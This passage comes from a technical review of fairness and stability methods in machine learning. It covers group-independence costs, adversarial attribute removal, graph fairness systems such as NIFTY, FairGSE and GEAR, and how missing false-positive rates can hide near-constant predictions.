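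A looser rule, requiring only that people less than ε apart get outputs less than δ apart, allows some correction. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the encoder z = x − 0.3s is acceptable, because an income difference below 0.1 and a group shift of 0.3 add up to less than 0.4. This encoder reduces the difference in group means from 1 to 0.7. Xu and Strohmer prove that some reduction is always possible when ε is smaller than δ. Their analysis covers only predictors that lose as little accuracy as possible, since a constant prediction or a random lottery would trivially satisfy both kinds of fairness.

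*Matching Code and Law* (2017) avoids the conflict by requiring individual fairness only within groups. It also argues that treating someone like a much less qualified person is hardly fairer than treating them differently from an equally qualified one. A Lipschitz condition does not prevent very different people from being treated alike, so |x − 0.5| can satisfy it even though it gives x = 0 and x = 1 the same score.

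Whether x or x − s is fairer depends on whether the difference in income reflects a real difference in reliability. Yeom and Tschantz distinguish the recorded outcome from the quality that a decision ought to depend on, which usually cannot be measured. They argue that the right test is demographic parity if the groups are equal in that quality and the data are biased, and equalized odds if the data are accurate. In the example, subtracting s corrects an error if income understates how reliable group 0 is, but it leads the lender to refuse good borrowers in group 1 if income is an accurate guide. Yeom and Tschantz consider both assumptions unrealistic and propose a range of intermediate ones. Measuring an encoder's stability cannot show which assumption is true.

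The choice can also be made through the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues suggest that affirmative action could treat the strongest members of one group as similar to the strongest members of the other, even if their records differ. Under such a measure, x − s is smooth but x is not, because two people with the same rank in their groups are at distance zero but have different incomes.

To compute x − s, an encoder has to know or infer a person's group. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that deep networks trained for demographic parity often infer it. The more strongly training enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from a network's internal state. They argue that such networks treat people differently because of their group and are likely to be unlawful in many situations under US law. Sharing a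 network's internal representations may also reveal the group attribute, even when the network's decisions are fair and seem to ignore it.

### What group independence costs

Zhao and Gordon calculated a minimum cost. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |base rate in group 0 − base rate in group 1|

The base rate is the share of a group that truly belongs to the positive class. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate by at most its error rate. So if two groups have equal approval rates but different base rates, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between the base rates. In the income example that difference is 0.38, which is the lowest total error that parity allows, and x − s reaches it.

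If the classifier leaves some parity gap, the minimum falls by the size of that gap. On the Adult census data, the difference in base rates between men and women makes the minimum 0.197 under exact parity. Zhao and Gordon trained a network against an adversary that tried to recover gender from its last hidden layer, with several weights on the adversary's loss:

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Sum of error rates | Difference in error rates |
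|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared with little extra error. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added far more error while barely reducing the gap. The theorem does not explain this added error, since the minimum error it implies rises by only 0.004. The training method probably discarded useful information that it could have kept.

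The last column concerns accuracy parity. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference in error rates between groups is at most the sum of the label noise, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the groups' best decision rules. Group independence removes only the distance between the distributions, and on Adult the difference in error rates hardly changed.

Group independence can also make equal opportunity worse. In the income example, a bank that uses x − s with a threshold of 0 approves every applicant in group 0 who would repay, but only 72% of those in group 1. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, report the same effect on real data. They compare group independence with class-conditional invariance, which requires the groups to have the same distribution of vectors only among people with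 the same outcome:

P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | Y = y, A = 1)

This version guarantees equalized odds and allows different approval rates when the base rates differ. To make the base rates differ more, Parikh and colleagues removed half of the positive examples from the group that had the lower rate. They obtained these results on a tabular dataset called Dutch:

| Training | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
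|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Group independence | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Dutch is the most extreme of their seven tests. Group independence widened the equalized odds gap in four and narrowed it in three, including both tests on chest X-rays, where AUROC fell by only 0.01. But the X-ray encoders still held a fair amount of information about the patient's sex. This fits Parikh and colleagues' explanation that the methods had helped in earlier work because they did not fully remove the attribute.

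Class-conditional invariance also has a drawback. If the sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, the encoder must give patients of different severity the same vector, which hides a difference a doctor would want to know about.

Jones and Glocker (2025) prove a more general limit in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. They call removal effective if it eliminates information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the representation still contains everything in the input that helps to predict the label on test data. Removal cannot be both when the training and test data have the same distribution. In their model, ordinary training keeps information only if it helps to predict the label, so removing any of it makes prediction worse.

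That assumption is an idealisation. Parikh and colleagues found that ordinary networks encoded more about group membership than prediction required, since class-conditional invariance removed some of this information while lowering AUROC only slightly. The proof is also not an argument against flip invariance in general. If the recorded attribute adds nothing once the other fields are known, an encoder loses nothing by ignoring it, as z = x shows.

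Removing group information can be worthwhile when the test data differ from the training data, because a link between group and label may exist only in a biased training set. Jones and Glocker trained medical image classifiers on biased data and tested them on unbiased data. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without lowering it for the other when the groups were easy to tell apart from the images. It substantially lowered accuracy for both groups when they were hard to tell apart.

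### Why a failed adversary proves little

An adversary that fails to recover the attribute may have been too weak. Suppose the representation z is always 0 in group 0, and is 1 or −1 equally often in group 1. Logistic regression gives z a weight of zero, because 1 and −1 are equally strong evidence for group 1, so it predicts the same probability for everyone. But a vendor who takes the absolute value of z can identify everyone's group.

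A more powerful adversary can also fail if its loss function doesn't capture the pattern. Suppose the attribute is age, with z = 0 for everyone aged 45 and z = 1 for equal numbers of people aged 25 and 65. An adversary that minimises squared error will predict 45 for everyone, however large its network is, even though z = 0 only for people who are 45. In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) warn that adversarial training with common losses may miss some kinds of dependence.

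*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) instead limits mutual information, which measures how much z reduces uncertainty about the attribute. The paper proves that this limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses z. However, mutual information is hard to estimate. The paper's training objective combines two estimates and gives one twice the weight that the formula calls for, because this worked better in experiments. With that weight, the objective is no longer an upper limit on the mutual information, so a low value does not guarantee a small parity gap.

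Parikh and colleagues tested their representations with five kinds of classifier and found that no method had removed the attribute completely. On the tabular datasets, the best of the five still recovered it with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.58, slightly better than guessing. Even if all five had failed, another kind of classifier might have recovered it.

### Fairness as stability under a changing population

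Taturyan and colleagues propose to define fairness itself as a kind of stability. In their definition, a classifier is fair if the distribution of its predictions changes by at most ε under every perturbation in a chosen class. Different classes of perturbation give different kinds of fairness:

- Moving each person's record by up to ρ gives individual fairness, with ε = L · ρ.
- Changing the share π of people who belong to group 1 gives demographic parity.
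- Changing that share only among people who deserve the good outcome gives equal opportunity.

In both group versions, the rate of positive predictions, rate(π), changes linearly as π goes from 0 to 1, as in the first section's bank example. The Lipschitz constant of this line is the usual fairness gap.

This definition mostly renames the existing notions. The rate changes most between π = 0 and π = 1, so limiting that change is the same as limiting the gap, as Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge. One kind of stability also does not imply another, even though they are defined in the same form. If a bank approves everyone with x above 0.5, its score changes little when one person's income does, but its approval rate rises from 31% to 69% as π goes from 0 to 1. If it uses x − s instead, its approval rate does not depend on π, but flipping a person's s changes their score by 1. Taturyan and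 colleagues describe the methods needed for individual and group fairness as structurally different, and they develop only those for group fairness.

Their method does add something new by controlling the level of the rate as well as the gap. For a target rate t, it limits

average of (rate(π) − t)² = variance of rate(π) + (average rate − t)²

where π varies over a range of possible populations. The variance is proportional to the square of the fairness gap. A bank that approves 30% of each group has no gap, but it would still miss a target of 60%. In one experiment, Taturyan and colleagues trained classifiers on income data from California and tested them on 11 other states. Their method stayed closer to the target rate than the others did, with similar or better accuracy. On Adult, however, it lost more accuracy than its competitors when the aim was a small parity gap.

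The guarantee assumes that only the mix of groups changes and that the people within each group stay the same. Parikh and colleagues tested a different change, in which the groups' base rates diverged after training. The parity gap of their group-independent models grew from 0.02 to 0.19, while class-conditional invariance kept the equalized odds gap small.

### What stability does for each definition

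The earth mover's bound also applies to equal opportunity if one compares only the people who deserve the good outcome. The groups can be closer together under this comparison. In the income example, the average incomes of those who would repay differ by 0.37, compared with 1 for all applicants. In the table, L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant and W is the earth mover's distance between the groups' inputs.

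| Definition of fairness | What stability does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flip invariance | Helps within a bound | A flip moves the vector by at most L times the size of the flip, which may still be enough to change a decision. |
| Counterfactual fairness in the causal sense | Helps within a bound | The output changes by at most L times the distance between a person's actual and counterfactual records, which may be large. |
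| Individual fairness | Helps within a bound | People with similar records get similar outputs, but the chosen measure may also count people with very different records as similar. |
| Group independence | No guarantee | The group means differ by at most L · W, but even a tiny difference can reveal the group. |
| Demographic parity | Helps within a bound for average scores, no guarantee for decisions | Average scores differ by at most L · W, but a threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large gap. |
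| Equal opportunity | Helps within a bound for average scores, no guarantee for decisions | The same bound applies, with W measured only among people who deserve the good outcome. |
| Accuracy parity | Can conflict | Equalising error rates can move the decision boundary towards a tightly clustered group. |

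## Second point of dispute: whether the joint gains hold up

A network that gives nearly everyone the same label could have low unfairness and instability scores and small gaps between groups. Readers can't tell whether NIFTY and similar systems have achieved anything more without knowing how many people get each label and how many of those labels are wrong.

### Constant predictions on German credit

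Agarwal and colleagues report F1 as well as AUROC. F1 rewards a network for finding the truly positive people without adding too many others:

F1 = 2 · true positives / (people predicted positive + people truly positive)

The German credit dataset contains 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones. If good risks are the positive class, a network that approves all 1,000 clients has an F1 of 2 · 700 / (1,000 + 700), or 82.4%. NIFTY with a GCN had an F1 of 81.98%, slightly lower than approving everyone would give.

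Agarwal and colleagues do not say outright which class is positive, but their results fit only if good risks are. If bad risks were positive, labelling everyone positive would give an F1 of 46.2%. A network could reach 82% by finding 246 of the 300 bad risks with 54 false alarms, but its AUROC would then be at least 75.7, and NIFTY-GCN's was 70.3.

An F1 near 82.4% does not prove that a network approves everyone, because very different networks can reach it:

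| Clients approved | Good risks approved | Bad risks approved | F1 (%) | False positive rate (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 574 | 126 | 82.0 | 42 | 70 |
| 900 | 656 | 244 | 82.0 | 81 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 82.4 | 100 | 50 |

Agarwal and colleagues report neither the positive rate (the share of people predicted positive) nor the false positive rate (the share of truly negative people predicted positive). With both rates, preferably for each group, readers could tell these networks apart.

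NIFTY-GCN's parity gap averaged 15 points, so on average it refused at least 15% of one sex and approved at least 15% of the other, which a constant prediction cannot do. With GIN, the gap was only 4.4 points and the F1 was 82.8%, so that network may have been much closer to approving everyone.

A network can also look stable merely because it refuses few people. If it approves a share p of clients, replacing its labels with random ones at the same approval rate would change a share 2p(1 − p) of them, which is 42% for p = 0.7 and 18% for p = 0.9. Noise changed 11.84% of plain GCN's labels and 4.48% of NIFTY-GCN's. If both networks approved 70% of clients, instability fell from 28% of the random level to 11%. But if NIFTY raised approvals from 70% to 90%, instability fell only from 28% of the random level to 25%.

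There is some sign of such a shift. With three of the five networks, NIFTY raised F1 on German credit but lowered AUROC. One would expect this if a network ranked people less well but approved more of them.

### False positives in fair graph networks

In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that several graph networks with small group gaps gave nearly everyone the same label. They compared plain GCN with seven fairness methods: FairGNN, EDITS, FairVGNN, FairSIN, FairINV, DAB-GNN and FairGP. They did not test NIFTY. The table shows results on Credit defaulter for the five existing methods with the smallest parity gaps and for FairGSE, their own system.

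| Method | Accuracy (%) | False positive rate (%) | Parity gap (points) | Opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.7 | 46.0 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 84.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 78.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| FairVGNN | 70.8 | 90.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| FairINV | 57.4 | 70.9 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 41.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |

The positive class makes up 78% of this dataset, so labelling everyone positive gives an accuracy of 78% and an F1 of 87.6%. FairSIN's scores were almost the same, with an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of 87.6%. A reader who saw only accuracy, F1 and the group gaps would conclude that FairSIN was the fairest method and one of the best at prediction.

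The positive class is probably reliable borrowers, since Ye and colleagues describe false positives as unreliable borrowers whom the model treats as reliable. They also describe the positive class once as people who default, but that would imply an implausible default rate of 78%. If the positive class is reliable borrowers, FairSIN classified almost every defaulter as reliable.

The problem was much smaller on two graphs from Pokec, a Slovak social network, where the classes are nearly equal in size. On one, every method had a false positive rate between 18% and 33%. On the other, only FairVGNN went above 40%, and its rate varied widely between runs.

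FairGSE tries to reduce group gaps without this side effect by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for every link. It chooses the weights to increase a quantity called two-dimensional structural entropy:

H = −Σ over people (d / V) · log(d / V_s) − Σ over groups (g_s / V) · log(V_s / V)

Here d is the total weight of a person's links, V_s is the sum of d over the person's group s, V is the sum of d over everyone, and g_s is the weight of the links that leave group s. The entropy is higher when link weight is spread evenly within each group and when more of it connects people in different groups. Another term in the training loss keeps people's vectors on the reweighted graph close to their vectors on a reference graph, which starts as the original graph and changes slowly.

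On Credit defaulter, FairGSE cut the parity gap by about two-thirds compared with plain GCN, with a slightly lower false positive rate and about the same AUROC. A model can therefore have a much smaller gap without making nearly constant predictions. The advertised 39% reduction in false positives is less general than it sounds, because it matches the comparison with FairVGNN on one Pokec graph (18.5% for FairGSE against 30.4%). FairGP's rate on that graph was 19.0%, almost as low as FairGSE's.

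Ye and colleagues also state an upper limit on the false positive rate of any classifier trained on the vectors. No useful limit of this kind can exist, because a classifier can ignore the vectors and label everyone positive. The case for FairGSE therefore rests on its experiments, which did not measure flips or noise.

### Changing more than one field

Flip tests have another weakness. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, object that changing one person's recorded attribute ignores the attributes of that person's neighbours and everything the attribute has caused, such as where the person lives and whom they know. Their definition extends the causal version of counterfactual fairness to a whole graph:

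P( Z_i(S←s′) | observed graph ) = P( Z_i(S←s″) | observed graph )

Here s′ and s″ are any two ways of assigning the attribute to everyone. Z_i(S←s′) is person i's vector in the graph that would have existed under s′, including any differences in fields and links.

Their system, GEAR, first extracts a subgraph for each person, made up of that person and the 19 others who rank highest on an importance score based on random walks. An autoencoder compresses each record in the subgraph into a vector, then learns to rebuild the fields and links from these vectors and the sensitive attributes. An adversary learns to predict the subgraph's average sensitive attribute from the vectors alone, and the autoencoder learns to make that prediction fail. The rebuilt graph therefore has to get its information about the sensitive attributes from the attributes supplied separately. Changing those attributes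 and rebuilding the subgraph produces a counterfactual in which other fields and links change as well.

GEAR makes one copy with the person's own attribute changed and others with the neighbours' attributes set at random. A second encoder, which produces the final vectors, minimises

prediction loss + λ · average of [ (1 − λ_s) · D(z, z_own) + λ_s · D(z, z_neighbours) ]

plus a standard penalty on large weights. D is a distance such as cosine distance, z is the person's original vector, and the other two vectors come from the altered copies. Ma and colleagues set λ to 0.6 and λ_s to 0.4.

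To test the result, they set the attribute to 1 for none, half or all of the people, generated the corresponding graphs and counted how many predicted labels changed. They knew the true causal model only for their synthetic data. For Recidivism and Credit defaulter, they fitted a simple model that shifts each field by the difference between the group averages, so those results depend on that model being roughly right.

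| Data | System | Changed labels (%) | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GraphSAGE | 17.2 | 71.2 | 5.3 |
| Synthetic | NIFTY-GraphSAGE | 14.7 | 66.4 | 4.8 |
| Synthetic | GEAR | 0.2 | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Recidivism | GraphSAGE | 8.8 | 85.4 | 8.6 |
| Recidivism | NIFTY-GraphSAGE | 1.3 | 82.3 | 4.7 |
| Recidivism | GEAR | 0.3 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| Credit defaulter | GraphSAGE | 6.2 | 73.9 | 10.9 |
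| Credit defaulter | NIFTY-GraphSAGE | 0.4 | 75.1 | 9.4 |
| Credit defaulter | GEAR | 0.1 | 75.5 | 10.4 |

On the synthetic data, where the attribute shifts other fields, NIFTY barely helped GraphSAGE and made GCN worse, raising its share of changed labels from 10.1% to 20.8%. This supports the objection that an encoder can be insensitive to the recorded attribute and still respond to its effects. But on the two real graphs, NIFTY's simple flips removed most of the sensitivity that this broader test detects.

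Better counterfactuals explain only part of GEAR's advantage. When Ma and colleagues trained GEAR without altered copies, 1.2% of labels changed on the synthetic data, compared with 14.7% for NIFTY. Some other part of the design, perhaps the small subgraphs, must account for most of that difference. On the real graphs, the version without altered copies changed 2.7% and 2.8% of labels. Plain flips lowered these figures to 0.7% and 0.4%, and the generated counterfactuals lowered them to 0.3% and 0.1%.

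### Recovering the missing error rates

Because Ma and colleagues report accuracy as well as F1, their results allow the check that was impossible for German credit. Let e be the share of predictions that are wrong, π the share of people who are truly positive, and TP the share of all people who are true positives. Then F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + e), which gives

TP = F1 · e / (2 · (1 − F1))

false positive rate = (e − π + TP) / (1 − π)

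For NIFTY-GCN on Credit defaulter, e is 0.303 and F1 is 0.792, so TP is about 0.577. With π = 0.78, false negatives make up 0.203 of all people and false positives the other 0.100. Dividing 0.100 by 0.22, the share of people who are negative, gives a false positive rate of about 45%. The result also confirms which class is coded as positive, since true positives could not make up 58% of all people if only 22% were positive. As a check, the same formula gives 45% for the plain GCN that Ye and colleagues tested, close to the 46% they report.

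| System on Credit defaulter | Changed labels (%) | Positive rate, calculated (%) | False positive rate, calculated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 4.2 | 69 | 47 |
| NIFTY-GCN | 0.4 | 68 | 45 |
| GraphSAGE | 6.2 | 68 | 36 |
| NIFTY-GraphSAGE | 0.4 | 71 | 41 |
| GEAR | 0.1 | 70 | 39 |

(The calculated rates are approximate because they use averages over ten runs.)

NIFTY cut the share of changed labels by about 90% for both networks, while the positive rate hardly moved. Nearly constant predictions therefore cannot explain its lower sensitivity to the attribute here. The table does not cover noise, but the original experiments provide some evidence. On Credit defaulter, NIFTY with the Jumping Knowledge (JK) network had an unfairness score of 0.02% and an instability score of 0.26%, yet its parity gap was 11.8 points. Its predictions rarely changed when the attribute was flipped or random noise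 was added, even though the parity gap shows that it did not give almost everyone the same label.

### Group gaps on a social network

NIFTY's reductions in group gaps are less reliable. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper posted online in 2025, tested NIFTY on one of the Pokec graphs, predicting people's field of work with region as the sensitive attribute.

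| Network | Parity gap, plain / NIFTY (points) | Opportunity gap, plain / NIFTY (points) | Accuracy, plain / NIFTY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 3.75 / 1.22 | 2.93 / 2.79 | 68.55 / 67.24 |
| GIN | 3.71 / 3.84 | 2.55 / 3.24 | 69.25 / 66.37 |
| GraphSAGE | 3.09 / 3.84 | 2.21 / 3.90 | 69.03 / 68.48 |

NIFTY clearly reduced the parity gap only for GCN, and accuracy fell for all three networks. The parity results for GIN and GraphSAGE are identical, including their variation between runs, so one may be a copying error. Wo and colleagues did not measure flips or noise, so these results do not count against NIFTY's main claim, but they suggest that the smaller group gaps in the original experiments may not carry over to other data.

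Wo and colleagues argue that flipped records and those GEAR generates describe people who do not exist. Their own system, Fair-ICD, looks for real people instead. If someone has a neighbour from the same group, it replaces that link with one to a similar person from the other group. This raised the average number of neighbours from the other group from 0.73 to 8.13. With GCN and an added adversary, the parity gap fell to 0.67 points and accuracy rose slightly to 69.06%.

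### Stability during training

*Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* uses "stability" to mean steady training. Its system, SFG, targets methods such as FairVGNN, from *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022). FairVGNN trains a generator to hide the fields that reveal the sensitive attribute, and also limits the encoder's weights on those fields. As the generator changes which fields it hides, the encoder has to adapt to different inputs.

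SFG limits how much the encoder's layers can stretch a vector in total. Multiplying the layers' separate limits can greatly overstate this total. Suppose one linear layer multiplies a vector's first coordinate by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a vector tenfold, so the product of their limits is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. A bound on the combined weights avoids this overestimate and leaves the encoder more flexible.

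SFG enforces the bound with a projected subgradient method, which uses subgradients because ordinary gradients don't exist where a function has kinks. The method updates one layer at a time on a random batch of data, holding the other layers fixed. If a step breaks the limit, the method moves the layer's weights back to the nearest permitted values. For example, if the other layer has a weight of 2 and the limit on the product is 4, a step that takes this layer's weight to 2.3 is projected back to 2. SFG also changes the training loss so that only people whose loss exceeds a threshold affect the update. This is meant to stop the network from overfitting some people in pursuit of fairness.

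*Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* reports that, on three real-world datasets, SFG trained more steadily than other adversarial methods and did better on both fairness and predictive performance. This is evidence that limiting weights can help a network learn group fairness, but not that the trained network resists changes to its inputs. An encoder that computed 10 · income + 5 · s after every training step would be perfectly steady in training, but an error in someone's income would still change its output by ten times as much.

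SFG's bound may still make networks less sensitive to noise. Testing this would require perturbing records after training and comparing the effect with the distance between classes. *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness* (Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi, 2024) comes closer to addressing stability in this sense, because it bounds how much the output changes when the input does.

### An experiment with four versions

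NIFTY's ablation, LCIFR's comparison of rules, and Rivas and Frank's budget study each lack a comparison needed to separate the effect of fairness training from that of stability training. A direct test would give one encoder two separate penalties:

loss = classification loss + λ_F · movement under flips + λ_S · movement under small perturbations

Setting each weight to zero or a positive value produces four versions. Suppose that, at equal accuracy, they gave these invented results:

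| Version | Labels changed by flips (%) | Labels changed by perturbations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 20 |
| Fairness only | 1 | 19 |
| Stability only | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0.5 | 7 |

Stability training would then have made the encoder much less sensitive to flips, while fairness training would have improved stability only a little. If perturbations instead changed 12% of labels in the last version, adding fairness training would have undone part of the gain from stability training.

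The versions need to be compared at equal accuracy because any penalty that interferes with learning can make predictions vary less. The experimenter would train each version at several penalty weights and compare the resulting models that have the same balanced accuracy and positive rate. The version with neither penalty would probably be more accurate, so the experimenter would need to lower its accuracy in another way, such as by shortening training or using a smaller vector. If that version became just as stable, the gain in stability could not be credited to the penalties in particular.

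The experimenter would then freeze each encoder and train new classifiers on its vectors, as an outside vendor would. They would test each new classifier with random noise and a worst-case search for perturbations, using the same size limits for every version. Reporting true and false positive rates for each group would show whether a smaller gap came from better decisions or from giving more people the same label. The same design could test group independence by replacing the flip penalty with an adversary that predicts the attribute.

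The German credit dataset is too small for such a comparison. NIFTY-GIN's unfairness score there was 0.08%, which is what one changed label would produce over five runs with 250 test cases each. On Credit defaulter, a quarter of the data is 7,500 people, so a difference of one percentage point would be 75 labels in each run.
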